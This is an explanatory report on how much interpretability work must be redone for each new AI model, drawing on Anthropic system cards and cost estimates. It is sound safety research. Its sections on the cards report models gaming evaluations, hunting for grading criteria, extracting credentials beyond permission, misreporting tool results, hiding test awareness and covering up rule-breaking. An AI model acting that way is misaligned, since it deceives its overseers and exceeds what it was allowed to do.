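The division between steps and timing matters more to an interpretability team than the averages do. An analysis of the base model could supply a list of reasoning steps, and such short lists seem fairly stable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-entry SAE on one model from five random seeds, 93% of the entries matched. But the base model's analysis would not include the rule for when to take each step, because the reasoning model learned that rule later. The team would still have to reverse-engineer the rule, even when recombination explains most of a new ability.

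### A multi-step task under both views

A hypothetical successor model can move a company's customer records from one database to another. It reads the old layout, writes a conversion script, tests it on a copy, finds that the dates came out wrong, fixes the script and continues, taking 20 steps in all. Its predecessor could do any one of these steps on request but almost never finished the whole job.

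The successor might have no new mechanism. If the old model got each step of a 20-step task right 85% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would finish $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%, of its attempts. A successor that got each step right 98% of the time would finish $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Users would see a new ability, although the successor only made fewer mistakes.

Or the successor might do something that its predecessor never did, such as keeping an internal record of which steps have failed and returning to them later. The old analysis would apply differently in each case:

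| Part of the old analysis | If the successor does the same steps more reliably | If it has a new way to track progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for features such as "SQL code" or "error message" | Apply, once the team finds the new directions | Apply, once the team finds the new directions |
| Circuits for single steps, such as matching a column to its name | A good place to start, though more heads may be involved | Still useful, but don't explain how the model finishes the job |
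| A probe for "the last command failed" | Useful after rebuilding or mapping | Detects the failure, but not what the model does about it |
| An account of when the model checks its work | Needs redoing, as the timing may have changed | Needs redoing, and may have no counterpart |
| A safety argument that the model can't finish long tasks | No longer holds | No longer holds |

The last row doesn't depend on which view is right. If a developer considered the old model safe to connect to a live database because it couldn't finish the job, that reason no longer applies to a new model that can, even if every feature and circuit carries over.

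Before choosing where to spend its time, a team could measure the old model's success on each step separately and compare the predicted completion rate with the actual one. If the 4% prediction were right, the old model would have about a 2% chance of failing all of 100 attempts. That result would suggest that something was missing, such as the ability to recover from its own mistakes. The team could also give the old model the successor's half-finished work and see whether it could continue.

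If the successor is a fine-tuned version of the old model, the team could copy activations between the two, as Prakash and colleagues did, to find which parts account for the improvement. If the successor is trained from scratch, the team would need a stitch, and the old model may rarely reach some of the states the stitch has to cover, such as the state just after fixing an error.

### When the new part matters most

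Whether the old analysis transfers least to new abilities depends heavily on how the developer produced them. It is likely to help least after distillation from a stronger model or training on material containing skills the old model lacked. It should help more after RL or preference tuning from the same base, although the order of training may matter. QwQ finished with RL, yet its results looked like those of the distilled models. A release that combines several methods could therefore contain both new and recombined mechanisms.

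The claim that new abilities matter most for safety holds when the danger comes from skill. For instance, researchers need to analyse how a model finds and exploits software flaws, and they can learn little about this from a predecessor that couldn't do it. The claim is weaker for dangerous tendencies, since Kassem and colleagues could often produce a fine-tuned model's new behaviour by steering its base model.

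The most worrying case may be an old tendency combined with a new skill. A feature that makes a chatbot flatter users could lead its successor, when managing a company's accounts, to approve a payment it should have questioned. To catch this, the team would have to trace which old features influence the new skill.

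## What AI laboratories redo for each release

Laboratories examine each new model before release, so they can't wait for researchers to settle how much carries over. Their system cards, the reports they publish with their models, give some idea of which earlier work they reuse. Anthropic's releases are the easiest to compare because it has described interpretability work in a series of cards since Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. Much of that work uses snapshots, copies of a model saved at different points in training.

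### Comparing snapshots of Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers two ways of finding out what training changed. One compares the internal representations of different snapshots. The other, logit diff amplification, compares their outputs. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate token before it converts the scores into probabilities. In its usual form, the method generates text using

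$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

which exaggerates whatever training did. Suppose training raised the logit of a harmful continuation by 1 and left the others alone. With $\alpha = 5$, the odds of that continuation are $e^5$, or about 150, times what they are in the trained model. If it would normally appear once in 10,000 samples, it now appears in about 1.5% of them. The method needs no dictionary, so a team can use it on the next model without rebuilding anything.

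The comparison of internals found signs of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, some features became active when Sonnet 4.5 read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Anthropic concluded that this recognition "grew more salient during training". When researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. Tests might therefore make a model look better behaved than it is in real use.

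Anthropic has repeatedly studied evaluation awareness in its interpretability work since then. In November 2025, it again suppressed the relevant representations and compared snapshots for Opus 4.5.

### One dictionary for many snapshots of Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains most clearly which network each tool came from. The team trained an SAE on the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the network, using one snapshot from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. They then ran the SAE on other snapshots and found that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable.

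Anthropic reuses dictionaries, but the reuse it describes is within one model's training. Stable reconstruction error also doesn't show that a dictionary's labels stayed correct. Galichin and colleagues found that a base model's SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations fairly well while using different entries than it uses for the base model. Two post-training snapshots are probably more alike than a base model and a chat model, but stable error still doesn't rule out this problem.

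Anthropic also fine-tuned an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 to take in a single activation vector and describe it, and called the result an activation oracle. When the team gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the start of a rhyming couplet, the oracle's description of the activation at the line break suggested that the next line would probably be about a rabbit. The team kept using the oracle on later snapshots and still found its explanations relevant and useful.

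For some transcripts, the researchers drew attribution graphs, which trace the features that led to a particular output. In one test, a tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. The graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and attended to that result instead of the tool's output. The team had suspected a deliberate lie because features for deception were active. Deception features did become active after the model gave its answer, which suggests that it then represented its own report as misleading.

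A team that saw the same kind of mistake in the next model would know to check whether the model had computed the answer in advance. Anthropic trained crosscoders specifically for the graphs, but the card doesn't state which snapshot it trained them on.

For model diffing, the researchers looked by hand at the SAE features whose activity had risen or fallen most between several post-training snapshots:

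- On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features for science-fiction AIs became less active.
- On honesty tests, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active.
- On tests for excessive agreement with users, features for scepticism about the supernatural became more active.
- A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active on a wide range of tests.

The team found nothing especially concerning, whereas the same analysis of Sonnet 4.5 had shown a "dramatic increase" in evaluation awareness. For Opus 4.6, the team compared only snapshots of that model, so the results show what its post-training changed but not how it differs from Opus 4.5.

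### New tools for Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described another SAE, trained on a post-training snapshot of the new model, again about two thirds of the way through the network. The team also trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to describe activations in words, following their approach for Opus 4.6, and renamed the tool an activation verbalizer. They used methods from earlier research to compute vectors for emotions, by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel them, and for personality traits, by contrasting the activations of models prompted to behave differently.

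The main addition was an automated pipeline that increased the scale of the analysis. It found SAE features for a fixed list of concepts, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Researchers sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deception, before people read the most worrying ones. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation became active while Mythos Preview searched the filesystem for its task's grading criteria.

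A team can rerun this pipeline on a new model's SAE to get new features for the same concepts. Anthropic also added features that had caught researchers' attention in individual transcripts. These would be harder to find again in a new SAE because researchers didn't choose them from a list of concepts.

Some Mythos Preview results suggest that a feature's label is a poor guide to what the feature does. In one case, the model lacked a credential it needed and tried to extract one from the memory of a running program. Researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, expecting more of this behaviour, but the model refused to continue. Weakening the feature also made the model search less for a credential, because it tried to do the task by ordinary means. In other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, and further strengthening led to refusals. Anthropic thinks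 the feature represents both the action and its negative connotation.

The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, so steering with the same feature might have different effects even on two snapshots of Mythos Preview. This is some of the strongest evidence in the cards against carrying over anything more than a feature's label, and it comes from snapshots of a single model, whose coordinates should be the most similar.

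The team also compared the pretrained base model with the final one by having both continue transcripts that stopped just before a misaligned action. During post-training, cheating on tasks and taking more initiative than the user wanted had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular representations. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases worked better and suggested that training had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

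They measured evaluation awareness with both the verbalizer and a probing vector, which they computed from matched prompts that differed in whether they called the situation a test. Using the verbalizer's judgments and the model's open statements, they found awareness in 7.6% of turns in simulated audits, with another 9.4% ambiguous. The model usually did not mention this awareness. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, only seven showed hidden awareness. But the probe's scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's judgments, so a difference between two releases could come from the tool rather than the models, as with the circuit-finding methods that Li and Subramani compared.

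### The same prompts on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after it published the Mythos Preview card, and repeated the large-scale monitoring for the new model. It also asked Mythos Preview to review a nearly final draft of the alignment section. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the review as mentioning that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models.

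Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, names the same five concepts for monitoring as the Mythos Preview card and uses the same top 1% threshold. It doesn't state which snapshot the SAE came from or whether the team trained a new one. Given the two earlier cards, a new SAE for Opus 4.8 seems most likely, but the older one might have worked well enough if training continued from the weights of Opus 4.7.

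To measure evaluation awareness, the Opus 4.8 card uses three vectors computed from matched prompts, as in the Opus 4.7 card. Only one of them, "Testing vs. Conversation", was also among the four vectors used for Opus 4.6. It is built from the same two sentences as before, which describe Claude either as an AI being tested or as one having a conversation with a user. The other two vectors concern monitored outputs and agents that behave differently when observed. The controls reuse a pair of prompts about a train that either arrived at or left a station.

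The team got new vectors for Opus 4.8 by rerunning old prompts, but reusing the old settings worked less well. For Opus 4.6, the researchers subtracted each vector at 0.1 times a standard length, about the strongest they could use without noticeably worsening the output. Subtracting any vector at the same strength measurably worsened Opus 4.8's output. One control damaged the model so badly that the researchers left it out of a chart. Another reduced the model's mentions of being tested about as much as the real vectors did.

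The effects on behaviour also changed. For Opus 4.6, cooperation with harmful requests and harmful system prompts increased most. For Opus 4.8, unprompted deception, unfaithful reasoning and important omissions also rose sharply. Anthropic notes that the damage to the output makes these results harder to interpret, but a team that assumed the Opus 4.6 finding held for Opus 4.8 would probably have missed part of the problem.

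The vectors also served as probes to test whether the model's activations distinguished simulated coding sessions from real ones. About 30% of the audit transcripts based on real sessions scored no higher than the median real session, compared with about 50% if the activations did not distinguish the two at all. Anthropic considers this roughly in line with the Opus 4.7 result, but cautions that the exact figures aren't comparable because the auditing pipeline had changed.

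A similar warning applies to emotion probes, which the team computes in the same way for each model. Anthropic has no robust evidence that the direction or size of a reading means the same thing for welfare in every model. It recommends comparing readings across different kinds of question within one model rather than comparing their sizes across models. However, it did reuse an earlier result about where to take the readings, which is about 60% of the way through the network, on the colon after the word "Assistant".

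The researchers ran the evaluation-awareness analyses on an earlier snapshot and expected the results to represent the final model. So even a card for a single release depends on some findings carrying over from the snapshot the team had time to study to the released model.

### What Anthropic rebuilds and what it keeps

These are the main tools for which the cards give enough detail to compare:

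| Tool or material | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Trained on a snapshot of this model | Trained on a snapshot of this model | Source not stated |
| Model that describes activations | Fine-tuned from an early snapshot | Fine-tuned from an earlier version | Source not stated |
| Evaluation-awareness vectors | Computed on this model from four sets of prompts | A probing vector computed from synthetic prompts | Computed on this model from three sets of prompts, one shared with Opus 4.6 |
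| Concepts that the card names for monitoring | Evaluation awareness, deception, distress | The same three, plus reward hacking and unsafe behaviour | The same five |

Anthropic mostly keeps what doesn't depend on a model's coordinates, such as prompts, code, lists of concepts and the approximate depth at which to read activations. It recomputes vectors, and it trained new dictionaries for at least two of these models. None of the three cards describes transferring a feature label from an older model, and the feature-finding pipeline makes this unnecessary for the listed concepts. This is what one would expect from the experiments on separately trained models, but it doesn't show that the older tools would have failed.

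Findings from earlier models mainly help researchers know what to look for in later ones. During the training of Opus 4.6, researchers noticed "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers and sometimes appears distressed. In one case, the model worked out that an area was 24 but kept writing 48, because training had rewarded the wrong answer. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature that was already active when the model read the problem. Opus 4.8's distress features flagged the same kind of behaviour, and its system card referred back to Opus 4.6, so the researchers already had a name for the pattern and a likely cause.

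Some of the apparent change between cards is only a change of name. The activation oracle in the Opus 4.6 card became the activation verbalizer in the next card and, for Opus 4.8, part of a "natural language autoencoder", in which one model turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text. But the questions researchers ask with the tool do change. For Opus 4.8, they looked for unspoken thoughts about how a grader would score the model's work. Such thoughts appeared unprompted in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though the researchers don't yet trust the method to give precise rates.

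A fixed list of concepts helps a team work quickly, but it directs attention to dangers the team has already thought of. The open-ended comparison of snapshots, which can reveal something unexpected, has its own section in the Opus 4.6 card but not in the cards for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added another exploratory method, in which a Claude-based agent can use SAE features and other tools to investigate suspicious transcripts. The agent found cases of knowing dishonesty, such as the model describing an image that nobody had attached while a "missing attachment" feature was active. But this method starts from transcripts that someone has already flagged.

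Evaluation awareness remains a concern in Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use.

### What the cards leave out

The system cards seldom make clear whether a new model continues from the old one's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the model an upgrade to Opus 4.8, which could mean either further training or a new training run. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, so a single dictionary might serve both. Counting release names would then overstate the number of networks researchers have to study.

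The cards for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 don't report testing an older model's SAE on the new one. Anthropic may have tried this and found that it failed, or may have thought it too unlikely to work. Training a new SAE may also be easy enough that nobody needed to try. The cards also don't state whether the new SAEs started from an older dictionary, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, or how much labour and computing the interpretability work took. Without this information, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it retrains its SAEs out of necessity or convenience.

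The examples are selective too. Anthropic shows some of the more notable and interpretable features, and a few of the many transcripts its monitoring flagged. It includes unflattering results, such as a model covering up its own rule-breaking, but readers can't see how many features were uninterpretable or how often a tool gave a false lead. Outside researchers can't rerun the analyses, because they don't have the model's weights or activations. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but it assessed the documents' transparency and verifiability and did not test the models.

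### Open dictionaries, rebuilt for each model family

Several groups have published SAEs for open-weight models, which makes it easier to see what they rebuilt. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. After Google released Gemma 3, DeepMind produced a new collection, Gemma Scope 2, for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs for the largest Gemma 2 model would not have fit the largest Gemma 3 model, because the residual stream had widened from 4,608 dimensions to 5,376.

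DeepMind also improved its tools when it changed models. Gemma Scope 2 uses a newer way of training SAEs and includes many more transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a module's output from its input. The new collection therefore took more work than repeating the first one would have, and some of that work would have been worthwhile even if Gemma 2 had never been replaced.

Other model families have their own collections. Llama Scope (2024) provides 256 dictionaries covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope covers Alibaba's Qwen models. Each collection gives outside researchers a starting point for one family, but they would have to match entries between collections themselves, as Lan and colleagues did.

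OpenAI has also trained different SAEs for different models. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE with 16 million entries trained on GPT-4. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes work with a different SAE, trained on the base model underlying GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad advice and used this SAE to study why the resulting models misbehaved more widely. One entry, which they linked to a "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The same SAE worked for all the fine-tuned versions, which had inherited GPT-4o's coordinates.

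## How much of the work must be repeated

No one appears to have published a measurement of what share of the work must be repeated for a new frontier model. The closest evidence is an 11-model study by Armstrong and colleagues, in which directions carried over from another model recovered anywhere from none to all of the effect of the target model's own directions, depending on the tool and on the text used to fit the map. Recovery measures how well an old tool works in a new model, not how many hours or dollars a team saves by using it. The study also left out dictionaries and circuits, which probably take up most of the work in a full analysis.

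An estimate has to combine partial figures on the work needed to make each product of an analysis, how much of that product carries over to the next model, and the work needed to confirm that it does. Published figures cover the first of these fairly well for small open models. The other two require a good deal of guesswork.

### What the first analysis costs

Training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a small model is cheap. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training an SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and evaluating it took ten minutes. At the $1 an hour that *FADE* (2025) assumes for such a processor, the training would cost about $24.

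Compute and storage requirements rise quickly for collections such as Gemma Scope, which has hundreds of SAEs, and for larger models, which take more compute to run and produce larger activations. At two bytes per entry, a residual-stream vector from the largest Gemma 2 model takes up about 9 kilobytes. Saving these vectors for 8 billion tokens, the number Paulo and Belrose used for a far smaller model, would take about 74 terabytes for a single layer. The largest Gemma 3 model has longer vectors, which would take up 86 terabytes. A team can recompute activations instead of storing them, but then it has to run the model again for every SAE it trains.

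Labelling often costs more than training. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, labelled 540 entries in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. For each entry, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the 40 passages that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. To score the description, a language model then used it to predict whether the entry would be active on other passages. The work cost about $50 ($5 for writing the descriptions and $45 for scoring them), or about 9 cents an entry. The SAEs have about 2.1 million entries, so labelling all of them at that rate would cost about $194,000.

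*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) estimated a lower rate for the same model, 2.35 cents per entry for both steps. The dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder, whose entries can write to several later layers at once, and labelling all 524,288 of them would cost $12,321. At these two rates, labelling the 16 million entries of OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 would cost between $376,000 and $1.5 million. A well-funded laboratory could afford either sum, but any such figure is rough, since similar procedures gave rates that differ fourfold.

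Collecting the example passages costs extra. *FADE* used about 4,920 processor-hours on this across all the models in the paper, or roughly $4,900 at its assumed price. The cost per entry was lower for larger SAEs.

### Labelling only part of the dictionary

Chen, He and Mesgarani reduce these costs by first finding the entries that matter for a task and labeling only those. For each prompt, they kept the 100 entries with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Over 2,000 prompts for indirect object identification, this left about 4,400 different entries, which would cost $103 to label instead of $12,321.

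That is a very large saving, but it covers only one narrow task, and the remaining entries don't fully explain the model's behavior even on that task. With 100 entries per prompt, the pruned version recovered about 35% of the 1B Llama model's preference for the right name, and with 800 it recovered about 75%. Pruning can also remove a part of the mechanism that a person would want to see. Reducing the limit from 100 entries to 50, for example, removed one that responded to the "and" joining two people's names.

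Another shortcut is to label only the stable entries, meaning those that reappear in several separately trained dictionaries. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Boltz-1, a model of proteins. Having a language model judge all 141 entries cost $28.76, while judging only the stable ones cost $2.94, about 90% less. The cost per successful find fell from $1.69 to $0.33, which implies about 17 finds from the full set and 9 from the stable entries, so the filter missed nearly half of them. The $2.94 excludes the cost of training the extra dictionaries.

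Neither shortcut helps much in showing that a model lacks a dangerous feature. An entry that matters only in rare situations may not affect the chosen task, and rare entries are also less likely to reappear in another dictionary.

### The cost of a circuit

The computing needed to find a circuit is falling. Chen, He and Mesgarani's method runs the model forward and backward once per prompt, whereas testing each active entry separately takes more than 4,000 forward runs. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also reports matching the accuracy of the best intervention-based methods with a fraction of the computing. Its tests include small transformers built to contain known circuits, so researchers can check whether the method finds the right ones.

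These methods return a list of parts and connections. Someone still has to work out what each part does, propose an algorithm and test rival explanations. Human time is therefore likely to be most of the cost of analyzing circuits, and it is also the hardest cost to estimate. If a researcher costs $100 an hour (an invented figure), a 40-hour week on one circuit would cost $4,000, enough to label about 170,000 dictionary entries at the lower rate.

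### A formula for the repeated share

Let $w_i$ be the share of the original cost that went into product $i$, such as the dictionary or the circuits, so that the shares add up to 1. Let $t_i$ be the part of that product that carries over to the successor. The rest, $1-t_i$, has to be redone at full cost. The part that carries over is not free either, because the team has to check it. Let $v_i$ be the cost of checking a piece of the product, relative to the cost of redoing it. The repeated share is then

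$$R = \sum_i w_i\big[(1-t_i) + t_i v_i\big].$$

Here is an example in which all the inputs are invented:

| Product | Share of original cost, $w$ | Carries over, $t$ | Relative cost of checking, $v$ | Contribution to $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.128 |
| Labels | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.132 |
| Circuits | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.450 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.710 |

The team would have to spend 71% of the original cost again. Because the shares add up to 1, the formula can also be written as

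$$R = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,t_i\,(1-v_i),$$

which makes the savings easier to see. A product saves a lot only if it was expensive, most of it carries over *and* checking it is cheap. If any of these fails, the saving nearly disappears. In the example, the labels save 0.168, the dictionary 0.072 and the circuits, despite being half of the cost, only 0.050.

So far, the formula assumes that the successor costs as much to analyse as the old model did. If it costs $g$ times as much, the old work still saves only $1-R$ of the *old* cost, so the share of the successor's total that is new spending is

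$$1-\frac{1-R}{g}.$$

With $R=0.71$ and $g=2$, this is $1-0.29/2$, or 0.855. The team would do 1.71 times as much work as the first analysis took, even after reusing everything it could.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time in the example gives these values of $R$, against 0.71 originally:

| Product | Nothing saved ($t=0$ or $v=1$) | All of it carries over ($t=1$) | Checking is free ($v=0$) |
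|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Labels | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Circuits | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

The share of circuits that carries over matters most, because circuits take the most work and most of that work is currently repeated. Raising $t$ for circuits from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers $R$ to 0.56, and lowering $v$ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.67. Doing both lowers it to 0.40, which is a larger reduction than the two separate reductions added together. Making the dictionary easier to check hardly matters, because checking it already takes little work.

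Published evidence suggests changing several of these invented numbers. For the dictionary, training an SAE took 24 hours and evaluating it took ten minutes, so $v$ is about 0.01. This check tests only reconstruction, not whether the labels still fit.

A $v$ of 0.2 is probably much too low for labels. When an old description appears to fit an entry in the new dictionary, the team can skip writing a new one but still has to score the old one on the new model. Scoring was $45 of the $50 in Andrylie and colleagues' budget, so $v$ would be about 0.9. At that value, reusing every label would save only 3% of the total cost in the example. Automated pipelines have made labels so cheap to write that reusing them saves little.

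Stricter checks also take more work. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a feature's label. Selected examples where the feature is active give weak support. Predicting the feature's activity on new passages gives moderate support, and difficult counterexamples that separate the feature from similar ones give the strongest. If the old analysis used only the weakest standard, checking its labels properly could take more work than producing them did.

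### Reusing the labeller

A team might save more by reusing the system that writes the labels. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to write labels. They added a dictionary entry's direction to the model's activations while it read a fixed prompt, and trained it to answer with a description of the entry. The trained model needs no example passages, so a team can label a new dictionary without first running the model under study on a large body of text.

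They tested it on entries whose existing descriptions seemed reliable, and a language model judged whether the new description agreed with the old one. The two agreed 52–81% of the time on unseen entries from the same dictionary, depending on the test set, and 56–66% of the time on a separately trained dictionary for the same layer. That is encouraging for a laboratory that retrains its SAE on a model whose coordinates have barely changed.

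To label dictionaries from other models, Meng and colleagues used a linear stitch to carry each direction into the 27B model's coordinates. Agreement fell to 17–39% for the 1B Gemma 3 and 32–49% for the 4B one. The 27B labeller did slightly better than one trained on the 1B model itself, but worse than one trained on the 4B model. All three models come from one family and share a tokenizer. The experiment also used a larger model to label directions from smaller ones, whereas a laboratory reusing an old labeller would usually need it to describe a stronger successor.

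The reference descriptions can be wrong too, so agreement with them doesn't measure accuracy. But a labeller that disagrees with them at least half the time can't replace the scoring step, which accounts for most of the cost.

### Why the check can't be skipped

It is risky for a team to set $v$ to zero for everything by assuming that old results hold until something goes wrong. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives an example. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%, although the models kept their names. The paper applies the same warning to interpretability.

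*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends a similar division of work for evaluations of AI systems. After a new release, teams can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow, but they need new evidence for claims about what the model outputs. It concludes that if releases come too fast to collect that evidence, the proposed use may be impractical, and the old evidence doesn't become valid by default.

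Even a method that works well on average has to be checked each time, because a team can't tell from the average whether its own result is a weak one. When Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions using only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the native effect, but the weakest recovered 44%.

### A rougher estimate from the evidence

Replacing the invented values of $t$ and $v$ with ones that the experiments suggest gives different answers for the two main kinds of successor. The cost shares are still invented, and several of the other inputs are only loosely connected to what the experiments measured:

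| Product | Fine-tuned successor | Successor trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary ($w=0.2$, $v=0.01$) | $t=0.9$, since old SAEs were about 9% worse than new ones on chat models | $t=0.4$, since starting from a carried SAE saved 30–50% of the training operations |
| Labels ($w=0.3$, $v=0.9$) | $t=0.5$, a guess, since some features respond to different inputs after chat training | $t=0.25$, the share of Pythia features with a very close match in Mamba |
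| Circuits ($w=0.5$, $v=0.5$) | $t=0.4$, since 72 of about 175 heads in a fine-tuned model's circuit were in the old one | $t=0.2$, a guess, since feature circuits often differ between prompts even in one model |
| $R$ | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The first result matches the earlier example by coincidence. The labels contribute almost nothing to either saving, so the weakest guesses in that row don't matter much. The dictionary and the circuits matter more, and the evidence for both comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters.

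These figures also assume that the old analysis was complete and correct. A team that had explained only a tenth of the old model would save at most part of the work on that tenth. But the formula leaves out methods and code, which carry over almost entirely. Including the work of developing them in the original total would lower $R$.

Automation could also change each part's share of the work. If software took over most circuit analysis, circuits would account for less of the total effort, and reusing them would save less. If only 10% of the analysis still holds for the next model, finding that 10% may then take more effort than repeating the other 90%.

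### The condition for keeping up

Suppose a full account of one model takes time $T$ and its developer releases a successor every $I$ weeks. If the cost shares are measured in time, updating the account for a successor takes $RT$. The team starts on each model when it comes out, or when the previous account is finished if that is later. While the team is behind, its delay changes with each release by

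$$RT - I.$$

If $RT$ is longer than $I$, the delay grows without limit. If it is shorter, the team catches up, and from then on it finishes each account $RT$ after the model's release. The team can therefore keep up only if

$$RT < I.$$

Suppose a full account of a model takes $T=26$ weeks, an invented figure, and a new model comes out every ten weeks, as is typical of Anthropic's Opus line. With $R=0.71$, each update takes about 18 weeks, so the team falls about eight weeks further behind with every release. To keep up, it would have to bring $R$ below 0.38 or produce a full account in 14 weeks. With $R=0.86$, it would have to produce the full account in less than 12 weeks.

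Time shares can differ a lot from cost shares. A team can label a million entries in parallel by paying for more requests, but dividing one difficult circuit among a hundred researchers is much harder. If circuits took 80% of the working time, and the dictionary and labels 10% each, the $t$ and $v$ of the first invented example would give an $R$ of 0.83 instead of 0.71.

The condition becomes harder to meet if analysis time grows with each model. If each successor takes 10% longer to analyse than the last, $T$ doubles after about seven releases, or in under a year and a half at ten-week intervals. To keep $T$ constant, the team would have to become faster at the same rate. Better AI systems might help, since AI already does much of the labelling.

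If two teams take alternate releases, each has twice as long. But unless a team waits for the other to finish, it updates an account that is two versions old. More will have changed across two versions, so $R$ is likely to be higher and the gain smaller than it first appears.

Meeting the condition may not be enough for safety either. An account that takes $RT$ to finish can inform the decision to release a model only if the developer has the finished weights at least $RT$ beforehand. Anthropic's teams work around this by studying earlier snapshots of the model.

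### Whether to aim for complete accounts

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into full explanations, and having to repeat the work affects each side differently. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, from a pragmatic one, which works on measurable stand-ins for safety problems.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the first in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defines its goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, and argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to the model. One of his main reasons for pursuing it is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that AI systems take in much of the detail of the world, and that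 no human could hold all of it. The commenter also doubted that people could reach a weaker goal Gao might offer in reply, which is to be able to answer any specific question about the system given enough time.

The weaker goal, if attainable, would suit frequent releases, because a team would do only the work needed to answer its questions. Gao's own goal concerns neural networks in general, so a thorough study of one small model could be worthwhile even if no one deployed that model. Researchers who study GPT-2 face no release schedule, so the keeping-up condition doesn't apply to them. It applies when someone wants to use a complete account of a particular frontier model as evidence that the model is safe.

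In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more pragmatic approach. They moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where they could measure whether their methods helped. With narrow tools, this approach is practical even when models are replaced often. If a probe takes an afternoon to build, a team can rebuild it for every release, and it makes little difference whether $R$ is 0.2 or 1.

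The drawback of targeting a specific problem is that someone must choose it in advance. A probe for deception may still work on the next model, but that model may also develop a different fault that nobody has a probe for. A proxy task can also stop resembling the real problem as models change, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. A complete account of a model would in principle avoid both difficulties, which is why full reverse-engineering still appeals to people who accept that it takes a lot of work.

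In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the speed of AI progress in calling for more investment in interpretability, so that the field would mature before models became extremely powerful. Goodfire, which sells interpretability research and tools, takes a similar position in *on optimism for interpretability*. The company is confident that people can build what is needed, and sees the open question as whether they can do so before superintelligent models are widely deployed.

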